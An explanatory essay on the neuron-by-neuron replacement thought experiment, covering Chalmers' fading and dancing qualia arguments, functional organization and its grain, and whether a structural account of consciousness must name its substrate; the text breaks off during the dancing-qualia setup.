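# Neuron-by-Neuron Replacement and Whether a Structural Account of Consciousness Must Name Its Substrate

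## Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces the neurons of a living brain, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same jobs, until no neurons remain. Philosophers use the case to ask what consciousness depends on. If it depends only on how the parts of a brain affect one another, the person should see, hear and feel just as before. If it also depends on living tissue, the person may lose some or all conscious experience during the operation, even while talking and acting as usual.

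In this debate, experience means what it is like for a subject to see, hear or feel something. Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as the redness of a tomato as someone sees it. A substrate is the material that makes up a system, such as living cells or silicon. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the physical mechanism that fills it. For example, the role of a device that protects an electrical circuit is to carry current up to a limit and cut it off beyond that. A fuse does this with a metal strip that melts, and a circuit breaker does it with a switch that trips. The surgeon in the thought experiment replaces each neuron with a different realizer of the same role.

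### From Pylyshyn to Chalmers

The version that later writers usually cite is a few lines in Pylyshyn's (1980) commentary *The 'causal power' of machines*. Pylyshyn was responding to Searle, who had argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, and that a mind needs the causal powers of a brain. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more brain cells, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, you would keep speaking as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it." Pylyshyn meant this as an unwelcome consequence of Searle's view. The passage concerns whether the words still refer to anything, and later writers turned the case into a test of experience.

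Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. The surgeon writes a program that simulates a clump, feeds it the same inputs, and fits relays that can connect either the clump or the program to the rest of the brain. The patient switches between the two with a button, and the surgeon removes the clump only once the patient is satisfied that nothing changes. Moravec retold the story in *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life* (1989). He was mainly interested in survival. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he defends "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process in a head and body, not the matter that carries them. Whether the patient remains the same person is a separate question from whether the patient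 still has the same experiences.

Steven Savitt wrote "Searle's demon and the brain simulator", which Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* dates to 1982. Cuda (1985) replaced the chips with homunculi, little people who know a great deal of neurophysiology and carry devices that can read and change the state of a neuron. In a series of operations, they take over the neurons of a man called Fred. Cuda did not offer the argument as a proof of functionalism, the view that a causal role is what makes a state a mental state, but aimed it at philosophers who, like Searle, think the mind is physical but reject functionalism. Arnold Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* swaps a chunk of brain for a gadget of wires and transistors, and stipulates that the gadget has the same causal relations to the rest of the brain.

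In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined that as the silicon spreads, the patient's field of experience shrinks while outward behavior stays the same. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but instead hears their own voice, which they can't control, report a red object.

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the fullest version. A silicon chip first replaces one neuron. Converters turn the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and other converters turn the result into the electrical and chemical output that the neuron would have given. When a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, a digital link replaces the converters between the two chips. The groups of chips grow until biochemistry plays a part only at their edges, and finally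 none at all. If glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, turn out to matter, chips replace them too. The system stays connected to the body throughout.

Chalmers uses this series to argue that experience survives the change of substrate, because otherwise it would have to fade, or switch back and forth, without the subject noticing. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) calls the fading version perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material.

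### A device with three parts

All these stories rely on the phrase "the same job". Chalmers makes it exact with a definition of functional organization. To specify one, you give:

1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. rules that fix how the state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous states.

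The definition leaves open what the components and their states are.

Take a device with three components, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. It has one input and one output, also on or off, and it moves in steps. At each step A takes the value the input had a step earlier. B takes A's previous state. C comes on if A and B were both on a step earlier, and otherwise goes off. The output copies C's previous state. C has no effect on A or B, so four rows cover every case:

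| Now | Next, if the input is off | Next, if the input is on |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | A off, B off, C off | A on, B off, C off |
| A off, B on | A off, B off, C off | A on, B off, C off |
| A on, B off | A off, B on, C off | A on, B on, C off |
| A on, B on | A off, B on, C on | A on, B on, C on |

The device detects two on signals in a row. Suppose everything starts off, and the device receives two on signals followed by two off signals. First A turns on, then A and B are on together, then B and C are on with A off, and finally all three are off and the output is on. A single on signal passes through A and B but never reaches C.

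An engineer could build it from relays, electromagnets that close switches while current flows through their coils. Each relay responds one second after its current changes. The input switch feeds A, a switch in A feeds B, and current reaches C only by passing through a switch in A and then one in B. C lights a lamp, again after a one-second delay. A plumber could build it from valves that open one second after water pressure reaches them and close one second after it drops. The pipes are laid out like the wires. A tap feeds A, a pipe through A feeds B, a pipe through A and then B feeds C, and C feeds a spout.

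The table describes both devices accurately. It specifies the number of parts, the number of states and the whole pattern of what leads to what, including what would have happened under inputs that nobody gave. It omits the copper and the water, the size and temperature of the parts, and the energy they use. It also omits what "on" physically is, which is a closed switch in one device and an open valve in the other. It doesn't specify how long a step takes, so a valve device that took an hour per step would fit it equally well.

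For Chalmers, a physical system realizes an organization when it divides into the right number of components, each with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among components, inputs and outputs match the specification. Philosophers dispute how much this demands, since a permissive enough way of dividing systems up might find organizations almost anywhere. Requiring causal dependencies excludes some systems that merely reproduce the right sequence of states. Three bulbs on a timer could flash in the same sequence as the run above, but the first bulb wouldn't cause the second to light up, and changing the input would have no effect.

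Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share their organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the requirement about states because a sleeping twin might share someone's organization but not that person's experiences. Similarly, a relay device with A and B on is not, at that moment, an isomorph of a valve device with everything shut. Putting the valves inside the relay device's housing would also require a converter from current to pressure at one end and from pressure to current at the other. Chalmers puts converters on the chips for the same purpose.

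### Grain

The same device also has coarser descriptions. The first two rows of the table have identical outcomes, so when A is off, whether B is on makes no difference to what follows. A and B can therefore count as one part with three states, a tally of recent on signals: none, one, or at least two. Each on signal raises the tally until it reaches the top state, and an off signal resets it to none. C comes on one step after the tally reaches the top state. The relay device therefore also realizes this complete organization with two parts.

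A machine that counts with a three-position ratchet wheel does too. The wheel machine and the relay device can be isomorphs at the coarse grain but not at the finer grain, because nothing in the wheel corresponds to B. Coarsening has limits, though. If the merged part had only the two states "both on" and "not both on", the description would no longer determine what happens next, because an on signal arriving in the state "not both on" sometimes leads to "both on" and sometimes does not.

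A finer description can distinguish systems that match under a coarser one. A relay's switch arm takes time to travel and may bounce when it lands, while a valve has to push through water, so the two devices no longer match when described millisecond by millisecond. Whether two systems have the same organization therefore has no answer until someone specifies the level of detail.

The replacement stories differ in how much of the brain's causal structure they preserve. Chalmers's chips replace neurons one by one. Moravec's program copies a clump of 100 neurons as a unit, and the surgeon sometimes merges several programs into a single, more efficient one. The clump's signals to the rest of the brain stay the same, but the pattern of causes inside it may change.

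Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough in the brain, though a coarser level might also be. This requirement sets a minimum level of detail but doesn't determine which of the grains that meet it to use. The relay device and the wheel machine respond alike to every possible series of inputs, so both grains meet the requirement in their case.

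The notes to Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, include two useful cautions. The first comes from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who compared human and octopus brains. The two brains have as much in common as the two species' pains do if the brains are described as loosely as people usually describe pain. A finer description reveals differences between the brains, but also between the functional profiles of the pains. It is therefore unfair to compare a loose description of the mind with a detailed description of the tissue and conclude that one mind can have many substrates. The second caution, from William Lycan, is that "neuron" can be a functional description just as "pain" can. A neuron fills a role in the brain, and its own parts fill roles within it, so the line between role and realizer depends on the level of detail in the description.

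### Absent and inverted qualia

Many philosophers doubt that organization, at any level of detail, is enough for experience. The absent qualia objection describes a system that has the relevant organization but seems to have no experience. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China, given suitable instructions, could realize the functional organization of a brain, and argued that it would be bizarre to attribute a group mind to the result. In Searle's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man opens and closes valves in water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle takes it as obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. He was arguing about understanding, but the example applies directly to experience.

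Both cases rely on intuition, and Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that 10<sup>11</sup> suitably organized neurons should give rise to experience, yet they do. Andy Clark, following Lycan, grants that experience can be absent from a system that matches a brain only in large functional units, but denies that this refutes a functionalism about fine-grained organization. Cuda's homunculi make the contrast between brains and crowds harder to maintain, since a series of small operations leads from Fred's ordinary brain to something very like Block's population.

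According to the inverted qualia objection, a system with the right organization has experiences, but its organization doesn't determine which ones. Two systems might sort colors identically and say the same things about them, even though a red object gives one the kind of experience that a blue object gives the other. Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan argued for cases of this type. If such a pair could also be functional isomorphs, the character of experience would have to depend on something other than organization, perhaps details of neurophysiology.

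How serious an objection these cases raise depends on the sense in which they are possible. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way, given what they are. Many philosophers hold that water without hydrogen is logically possible but metaphysically impossible, because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Nomological possibility is narrower still and requires that the actual laws of nature permit the situation. A rocket that travels faster than light is nomologically impossible, whether or not it is metaphysically possible.

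Chalmers finds it hard to deny that absent and inverted qualia are at least intelligible. If they are also logically or metaphysically possible, their possibility refutes both analytic functionalism, which holds that mental words mean functional roles, and the view that qualia are identical with functional properties. It does not refute organizational invariance, the principle Chalmers defends, which says that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have the same experiences under the actual laws of nature. Only a nomologically possible case, one those laws allow, would count against this principle. In Chalmers's view, a coherent story about an unconscious isomorph therefore does not refute it, just as a coherent story about a world without relativity does not refute Einstein.

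The laws of nature may also prevent silicon from doing everything a neuron does. Cao takes up that question but does not address organizational invariance. Chalmers answers that if no chip could match a neuron's function, a silicon isomorph of a brain could not exist, and organizational invariance would not apply to silicon brains. By the same reasoning, a patient who ended up paralyzed, another outcome Searle considered, would not be a counterexample, because the chips would have failed to preserve the brain's organization.

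## What follows if a structural account is complete

A structural account of consciousness describes a system by the relations among its parts or states, without saying what those parts are in themselves. Functional organization is one such description, and there are finer ones. Call an account complete if its description of a system fixes the system's experience, so that no two systems sharing the description differ in experience. If some structural account is complete, an argument about neuron replacement takes only a few lines:

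1. The account is complete, so any two systems that share its description share their experience.
2. By hypothesis, the brain made of chips shares the original brain's description.
3. The brain made of chips therefore has the same experience as the original.
4. If its experience differed after all, the account was incomplete, because the description left out something that matters to experience.

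Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, formally prove that if a structural account is complete, a replacement that preserves causal organization also preserves experience. In their notation, K is a system's causal organization, including how its inner parts would respond to interference, and Q is some property of its experience. They assume that a rule F gives Q from K alone, so that Q = F(K), and that F gives the same result whenever two organizations match part for part. If the original and the copy match, they therefore have the same Q. Kanai and Ma note that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The hard part is defending the assumption that F exists and specifying what a match requires.

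F can give the same value for different organizations, so a complete description may contain many details that make no difference to experience, as long as it includes every detail that does.

### A claim of supervenience

The first step is a claim of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. McLaughlin and Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), illustrate the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colors and shapes, because that arrangement cannot change unless the molecules do. Its price can differ, because price also depends on who painted it. According to step 1, experience depends on structure as the colors depend on the pigment.

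The "cannot" in step 1 may be metaphysical or merely nomological, meaning that it holds under the actual laws of nature. Under the Wiedemann-Franz law, for example, two metals at the same temperature cannot differ in how well they conduct heat without differing in how well they conduct electricity. This "cannot" is merely nomological if the laws of nature could have been different. Chalmers separates the strength of the laws connecting experience to the physical world from their shape, meaning which physical properties they connect it to. Organizational invariance is a thesis about shape, so even a dualist, who thinks experience is something beyond the physical, can accept step 1 if its "cannot" is nomological.

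Supervenience also has a weak form, which compares things only within one possible world, and a strong form, which compares them across worlds as well. Neuron replacement needs the strong form because part of the question is how a patient with chips compares with the same patient as they would have been at that moment without the surgery, and those two never exist in the same world. Mogensen words organizational invariance to cover isomorphs in any worlds the laws of nature allow.

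The relevant structure might also extend beyond the brain. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill, which is a dollar bill because of who printed it and where, not just because of its ink. If experience similarly depends on a person's surroundings, a complete description has to include them. The replacement scenario doesn't test that possibility, since the patient can keep the same body and surroundings throughout.

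### What the argument cannot do

The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to accept its first premise. Someone who thinks the patient with chips feels nothing can deny without contradiction that the description was complete. Mogensen sketches a biological view on which an experience is essentially a certain organized activity of neural tissue, much as water is essentially H<sub>2</sub>O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. On this view, the chips would reproduce the pattern of activity but not the experience, because they are not neural tissue.

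Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, rejects the premise on more general grounds. Williams argues that the qualities of experience belong to the concrete system that carries out an abstract description. Because the description leaves out that system, it could not give a full account of consciousness. This conclusion needs more support if a "full" account only has to determine what the experience is like. A list of pigments and their positions has no colors of its own, but it can determine what colors a painting has. Still, Williams's position is consistent, and the completeness argument does not refute it.

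Kanai and Ma conclude in their abstract that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain must identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks. This is stronger than what they prove, because the body of the paper allows a critic to deny instead that experience depends on causal organization alone. Such a critic doesn't have to identify a missing structure, but still has to explain, for example, why experience would require living tissue, rather than just assert that it does.

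The phrase "identical by hypothesis" begs the question if "identical" comes to mean "the same in every way that matters to experience," because step 2 then already contains the conclusion. If the phrase means only that the two brains share a stated description, it doesn't beg the question, since nothing about experience follows from that without step 1.

A dispute between Chalmers and Ned Block shows how easily this can happen. Chalmers imagines Joe, a patient partway through the replacement, whose experience has supposedly dimmed although Joe still reports bright colors. He finds this implausible partly because Joe has no functional disorder, since a functional isomorph of a healthy person must have processes that work as well as anyone's. Block replies that if Joe's experience really has dimmed, then Joe's introspection is failing badly, and that it begs the question to define a disorder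 so that isomorphs can never differ in whether they have one. Mogensen, who reports the exchange, finds the objection understandable but suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument. Block is right about this step. The hypothesis specifies how Joe's parts affect one another, but the two sides disagree about whether those parts still give Joe accurate access to experience.

Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith raise the possibility that only living cells could have a brain's organization. If that were so, step 2 would also be false of every silicon brain, whether or not step 1 was true.

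### Three senses of "complete"

So far, "complete" has meant that the description determines the experience. People also call an account complete when it explains experience, for instance by showing why a certain organization goes with the smell of coffee rather than another smell or none. And they may want it to identify what experience consists in, as chemists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O.

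The example of the metals separates these senses. At a given temperature, a metal's electrical conductivity fixes its thermal conductivity but doesn't by itself explain it, and conducting heat does not consist in conducting electricity. Bennett gives the simpler example of a circle, whose radius and area each supervene on the other, though they can't each be what makes the other so. Supervenience means only that things vary together. Bennett quotes Simon Blackburn's remark about it: "What is interesting is the reason why it holds."

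*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) draws similar distinctions among biological views. A biological state might be identical with an experience, ground it, or merely give rise to it under a law of nature. If the state grounds the experience, the experience exists in virtue of the state but is distinct from it. If every experience depends on a biological state in any of these three ways, a system with no biological states has no experiences. An argument that experiences are not identical with brain states would therefore leave open whether silicon could have experiences.

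The same goes for structural accounts. Kanai and Ma say that their result holds whether organization constitutes experience or only accompanies it under some bridging principle. Steps 1 to 4 would hold even if nobody could ever explain why organization and experience occur together.

### Leaving the substrate out

A complete account that never mentions neurons can still limit what could replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives Lawrence Shapiro's example of two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminum. The choice of metal makes no difference to how they pull corks, so an account of corkscrews needn't name either metal. The same account excludes butter without naming it, because a butter corkscrew couldn't do what the account requires.

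Saad describes a "tethering" view of consciousness on which experience depends only on functional organization, but only a functioning brain can produce that organization. The account would not have to name its substrate, even though only one kind of substrate could support experience.

Statements of "substrate independence" often conflate these claims. Saad quotes Chalmers's 2022 formulation that consciousness depends only on a system's organization, not its substrate. He also quotes several formulations from Nick Bostrom, including the claim that silicon processors could in principle do what the brain does for consciousness. Someone with a tethering view could accept Chalmers's formulation but reject Bostrom's claim about silicon.

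It is also coherent to suppose that experience depends on a material property that neurons share with a few other substances. A complete account would then have to name that property, although a conscious system wouldn't need neurons.

### Organizational invariants

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, swapping a small part for another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

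Most properties depend on more than the pattern of causal interactions among a thing's parts. An airplane on the ground could have the same pattern of interactions among its parts as one in the air, but it wouldn't be flying. A tube of toothpaste is no longer a tube of toothpaste if someone replaces the contents with peanut butter. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with metal and kept the causal pattern, the system would eventually stop breaking down food.

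A clock has properties of both kinds. Suppose a clockmaker replaces every steel gear with a plastic one that has the same teeth and turns at the same speed. The clock now weighs less and its gears can't rust, but it still keeps time, because timekeeping depends on how the parts drive one another and how fast. Chalmers's definition of functional organization leaves out how long a step takes, so a clock that took two seconds for every one-second tick could fit the same description while losing half an hour every hour. So timekeeping is an organizational invariant only if the organization includes the rate.

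The completeness argument is equally valid when applied to the clock's weight. If causal organization were a complete account of weight, the plastic clock would weigh as much as the steel one. Weighing the two clocks shows that this premise is false. No instrument checks the corresponding premise about experience, because an isomorph gives the same reports and passes the same tests whether or not its experience has changed.

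Chalmers thinks that states such as belief and learning are defined by their causal roles. Apart from whatever depends on the environment, they are therefore invariants, meaning that any system with the same causal organization has them. He doesn't think experience is defined by a causal role, so he needs a separate argument that it is also an invariant, like timekeeping and unlike weight. His replacement thought experiments are meant to provide that argument, though he presents them as reasons to find the alternatives implausible, not as conclusive proof.

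### The dilemma of grain

Adding detail to a description makes step 1 easier to defend and step 2 harder. A complete description stays complete when detail is added, because any two systems that share the finer description also share the coarser one. But fewer systems share a more detailed description.

If the description includes every physical detail, down to the last particle, completeness is close to trivial for a physicalist, who already believes that exact physical duplicates have the same experiences. Most dualists accept it too, provided the actual laws of nature stay the same. But a silicon brain doesn't share that description with a living one, so step 2 is false and the argument shows nothing about replacement. A silicon brain can share a coarser description, such as one at the level of neurons, but completeness is then a substantive claim that may be wrong.

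*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) introduces the term "critical level" for the finest grain that a theory of consciousness needs for any part of its account. A coarser description could group together systems that differ in consciousness. For computational functionalism, the critical level is the algorithm. On this view, two machines that run the same algorithm on different hardware don't differ in consciousness, but two that compute the same function by different algorithms might.

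Kanai and Ma give a small example of how much can depend on this choice. A device has two parts, x and y, each on or off. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, while y takes the previous value of x if the input is off and the opposite of that value if the input is on. The output copies x. If x and y are both off and the device receives a single on signal, x then comes on at every second step.

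An engineer could unroll the device into a long chain with a new pair of parts for each step. A third version could be a table listing the correct output for every possible series of inputs. For runs no longer than the chain, all three give the same outputs, so no one could distinguish them from a description of their inputs and outputs.

The original device, the chain and the table differ once the description includes the effects of interfering with their inner parts. To keep y off regardless of later signals, an engineer can pin one part in the original device but must pin a separate part for every step in the chain. The table need not contain anything that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma don't claim that any of these devices is conscious, and they leave open whether a lasting part like y matters to experience.

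The input-output description already meets Chalmers's minimum in this example, so his preference for neurons as the grain needs further justification. In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that an abstract description cannot pick out the right grain by itself, because many grains are compatible with it. They want the choice to rest on the system's own dynamics, tested by intervening on it, rather than on labels that an observer finds convenient. This rules out arbitrary divisions of a system, but they acknowledge that it doesn't determine which of the remaining structures bear on consciousness.

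Kanai and Ma argue that if experience depends on electromagnetic fields, energy flow or quantum effects, these belong in the structure that a copy must match. Adding whatever turns out to matter is a reasonable research policy, but it would protect completeness from any physical counterexample. To test a claim of completeness, someone has to fix the description first and then look for two systems that share it and differ in experience. A note in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* also warns that very fine descriptions push functionalism toward the view that only biological systems have minds.

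No real chip would match a neuron exactly at any level of detail, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version of their result. If the difference in experience between two systems is never more than some fixed multiple of the difference in their organization, then a close enough copy has nearly the same experience. They assume this limit rather than derive it. If a tiny physical difference could cause a large change in experience, the description would have to include that difference.

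### Five answers to an alleged difference

Suppose someone claims that the patient's experience changed even though the chips did everything the neurons had done. Philosophers disagree about what to make of the claim, and their answers fall into five groups:

1. **There is no difference.** Chalmers accepts both premises at a suitable grain and concludes that the patient's experience stays the same.
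2. **The finer organization differed.** The chips matched the neurons at one grain but missed some causes and effects at a finer one. Step 2 is false of the description that matters.
3. **The mechanism counts.** Experience depends on what fills the roles as well as on the roles themselves, so no description of roles alone is complete. Mogensen's comparison with water illustrates a view of this kind.
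4. **Physical causal structure counts.** Integrated information theory ties experience to the causal powers that a system's physical parts have over one another. As *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains, two systems can pass through the same overall states while their components interact in very different ways, and the theory then allows their experiences to differ.
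5. **An intrinsic property counts.** Experience depends partly on what the related things are in themselves, so no purely structural description is complete, however fine it is.

The inner workings of a cell have a functional organization of their own, so an appeal to finer organization is easily confused with an appeal to the mechanism itself. If an engineer matched that organization in another material, a theorist who had attributed the change in experience to the finer organization should expect the original experience to return, but one who thinks the mechanism itself matters should not.

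Some views combine these answers. Saad mentions theorists who think that functional organization fixes the structure of experience, such as which colors look alike, but that something else determines which qualities fill that structure. He suggests that this factor could be biological. On such a view, the patient might still see red as closer to orange than to green after the operation, even though all three colors would look different from before.

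## The view that organization alone fixes experience

Chalmers thinks the patient's experience does not change, because chips that preserve a brain's organization also preserve its experience. The completeness argument cannot support this claim because it assumes it. So he supposes the opposite, that an isomorph could lack experience or have experience of a different kind, and asks what it would then be like to be a brain partway through the operation. Chalmers (1996) gives a longer version of the argument in *The Conscious Mind* and answers more objections.

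### From Dave to Robot

Suppose the laws of nature allow absent qualia. A conscious person could then have a silicon isomorph that experiences nothing. Chalmers calls the isomorph Robot, and Mogensen calls the person Dave. Dave is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache. The fans are shouting, the air smells of junk food, and the players wear bright red and yellow. Robot gets the same inputs and behaves the same way, but experiences no color, noise, smell or pain.

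A series of brains links Dave to Robot, each with one more neuron replaced than the last. They all share Dave's organization, so their owners cheer, complain about the noise and admire the uniforms just as Dave does. Since Dave's experience is vivid and Robot has none, experience must disappear somewhere along the series. It could vanish with a single replacement or fade over many.

If experience vanished all at once during the replacement, swapping a single neuron for a chip would end a vivid experience of a basketball game. A surgeon could turn the experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this very implausible, if not bizarre. Any threshold, such as half or a quarter of the neurons, would be arbitrary. The laws connecting brains to experience would also contain a sudden jump unlike any in the known fundamental laws.

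Small causes sometimes have large effects, as when a slight disturbance in the air changes the weather weeks later. Chalmers replies that the dependence in such systems is still continuous, so disturbances of intermediate size have intermediate effects. If experience depended on neurons in that way, some brains in the series would have intermediate experiences, and experience would fade rather than vanish suddenly. Chalmers (2014) adds in *Mind Uploading* that a surgeon could divide the crucial part into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn. Either experience fades across the ten, or it disappears with one of them, which the surgeon can divide again, until everything Dave experiences would depend on one tiny component.

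The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Joe, the patient whose experience has supposedly dimmed, is halfway along the series. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees a faded pink, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe hears the shouting as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge. Experience might fade in other ways, perhaps by darkening almost to black, but it would have to lose its brightness and finer distinctions before it disappeared. If it stayed intact until the last moment, it would disappear suddenly rather than fade.

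Because Joe shares Dave's organization, he raves about the bright uniforms, claims to see many subtly different reds and complains about the din. If a belief is a state with a certain causal role, Joe believes all this too. He is then wrong about nearly everything in his own experience and has no way of finding out. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience might make such claims, since there would be nobody there to be mistaken. But Joe is conscious and rational. In every familiar case, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can judge their experience fairly accurately, and Joe would be an exception.

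Experience fades when people fall asleep, and dogs have a less rich experience of color than people do. But a drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake, and a dog is worse than a person at telling colors apart. In both cases function differs along with experience, whereas Joe's brain still distinguishes every shade that Dave's does. These comparisons help Chalmers by showing how unusual Joe would be, but they also show a limit of his evidence, because the familiar cases in which judgments keep pace with experience all involve differences in function. Applying this pattern to Joe is an extrapolation, and critics who think people often misjudge their own experience reject it.

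Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, and that someone in that condition might equally believe the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, reasons as well as Dave and seems perfectly sensible in conversation. This answer depends on Joe having no disorder, which Block disputes.

Searle's description of the operation avoids giving the patient false beliefs, because the patient knows that everything has gone dark, though he can't say so. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could support that knowledge. The remaining neurons are a subset of the ones that supported the patient's usual beliefs, and they are behaving as they always did. Searle surely doesn't think that the chips have acquired beliefs. Yet the patient is supposed to have gone from enjoying a basketball game to horrified amazement,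 with no corresponding change in how any part of the brain affects any other. Chalmers thinks that only a very strong form of dualism, on which the mind is independent of the brain's workings, could make sense of this.

In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia. The second is that fading qualia are not empirically possible. Someone who thinks a rational person could be as wrong as Joe denies the second. Mogensen denies the first, because he thinks that whether the patient is conscious might become indeterminate without the experience ever growing dim.

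Mogensen also notes that the argument closely resembles the sorites paradox, which assumes that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers replies that he does not assume that replacing one neuron can't make the difference between consciousness and its absence. He accepts that there could be a continuum of cases but rules out a large jump from rich experience to none, and he has separate reasons for thinking nobody could be in Joe's position.

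A more practical objection is that a chip has to release real chemicals to neighboring neurons and may have no room to store them. Chalmers answers that the chips need to work for only a few seconds, so a small supply would be enough, and that one could imagine a larger brain. Even if some pairs of systems had no workable intermediates, others presumably would, and it would be odd if organizational invariance held only for the pairs that had them.

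### Homunculi and populations

The argument doesn't depend on silicon. Chalmers runs the series again with homunculi like Cuda's replacing the neurons one at a time. If they are too big to fit in the head, they can work outside it by radio. One homunculus then takes on another's job as well as its own, keeping a written record of the state of each part, and this continues until a single homunculus does all the work by reading and changing marks on paper. This setup is much like Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that if the marks keep the original causal organization, the whole system has Dave's experiences. The homunculus need not share them, since it only facilitates the causal process.

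Chalmers reaches Block's population of China by gradually replacing Robot's chips with people. Engineers first spread the chips over many square miles and slow them down until signals arrive at a rate people can handle. People then replace the chips one at a time, until a whole population controls a body by radio. At every stage experience must continue, fade or suddenly disappear, and Chalmers finds fading and sudden disappearance as implausible here as in Dave's head. He therefore accepts that the population would be conscious. He notes that if it ran about a million times faster and fit inside a skull, it would look a lot like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons.

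A brain's organization is extremely demanding, so this view doesn't make consciousness easy to achieve. The three-part device described earlier has eight overall states and two possible inputs, which makes sixteen cases. If the next state in each case were picked at random, the chance of getting all sixteen right would be one in 8<sup>16</sup>, or about one in 280 trillion. Chalmers considers a system with a billion parts, each with ten states. The number of its overall states is a 1 followed by a billion zeros, and each must lead to the right next state whenever it occurs. He concludes that the Bolivian economy, another of Block's examples, would not have a brain's organization by accident.

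The argument also does not extend to everything that behaves like a person. Block described a machine that looks up each response in a giant table covering every possible series of inputs. Few people think this machine would be conscious, so the argument would prove too much if it covered the machine. Chalmers gives two reasons why it does not. First, the table need not contain anything like Dave's judgments, so a machine partway between Dave and the table would not have to be wrong about its experience in the way Joe is. Second, there is no obvious way to get from Dave to the table in small steps that preserve behavior, and a sudden loss of experience after a large step would be less surprising.

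Chalmers thinks a similar argument applies to systems whose organization is similar but not identical to Dave's. Organizational invariance alone is compatible with Dave's exact organization being the only one that produces experience. But one can imagine gradually changing his organization while he remains rational and keeps most of his beliefs about his experience. Chalmers thinks experience would very likely survive that change too.

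### Why fading cannot settle which colors Robot sees

Even if the fading argument shows that Robot is conscious, Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. The idea goes back at least to John Locke, who imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both would have learned the usual color words, so neither would ever find out.

Philosophers have offered cases that seem to show something like this, but Chalmers argues that none involves isomorphs. Someone whose nerves from the eye were crossed at birth might see inverted colors and talk like everyone else, but the crossed nerves are a difference in organization. Block imagined a planet called Inverted Earth, where the sky is yellow and grass is red. A visitor wearing color-inverting lenses would have ordinary blue experiences of the yellow sky. That shows at most that the same experience can occur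 in different surroundings. The visitor's brain works just as it did under a blue sky on Earth, so organizational invariance predicts the same experience.

The fading argument doesn't work for inverted colors. If Dave sees red and Robot sees blue, the brains between them might have intermediate experiences, perhaps of colors that Dave has never seen. Their owners would not be badly wrong about anything, because they would still be right when they claimed that two shades look different or that a color is intense. Chalmers therefore uses another argument, which compares two experiences in the same person.

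### Ten steps from red to blue

Dave looks at an apple and sees red, while a silicon isomorph in the same functional state sees blue. Between them is a series of brains, each with more of its neurons replaced by chips than the last. Marking the series at 10 percent chips, 20 percent, and so on divides it into ten stretches. In at least one of them, the experiences at the two ends must differ enough for a person who had both to notice.

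Some differences in experience are too small to notice. If the shade of a wall changes slightly enough, nobody sees a difference, but a thousand such changes can take the wall from red to blue, so at least some of them must change the experience a little. Let *d* be the largest difference in experience that an attentive person can miss, and let *D* be the difference between seeing red and seeing blue. Ten changes no larger than *d* would only lead from one shade of red to a slightly different one, so *D* is greater than 10*d*. At least one of the ten stretches must therefore change experience by more than *d*. This holds whether experience changes smoothly along the series or jumps.

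So there are two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers takes one to be the original brain, Dave's, and calls the owner of the other Bill. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit in one region where Dave has neurons. Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue, although any noticeable difference in experience would do.

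A surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Dave's head as a backup. Converters feed incoming signals to both the neurons and the chips, so the two circuits stay in corresponding states. A switch lets only one circuit at a time affect the rest of the brain.

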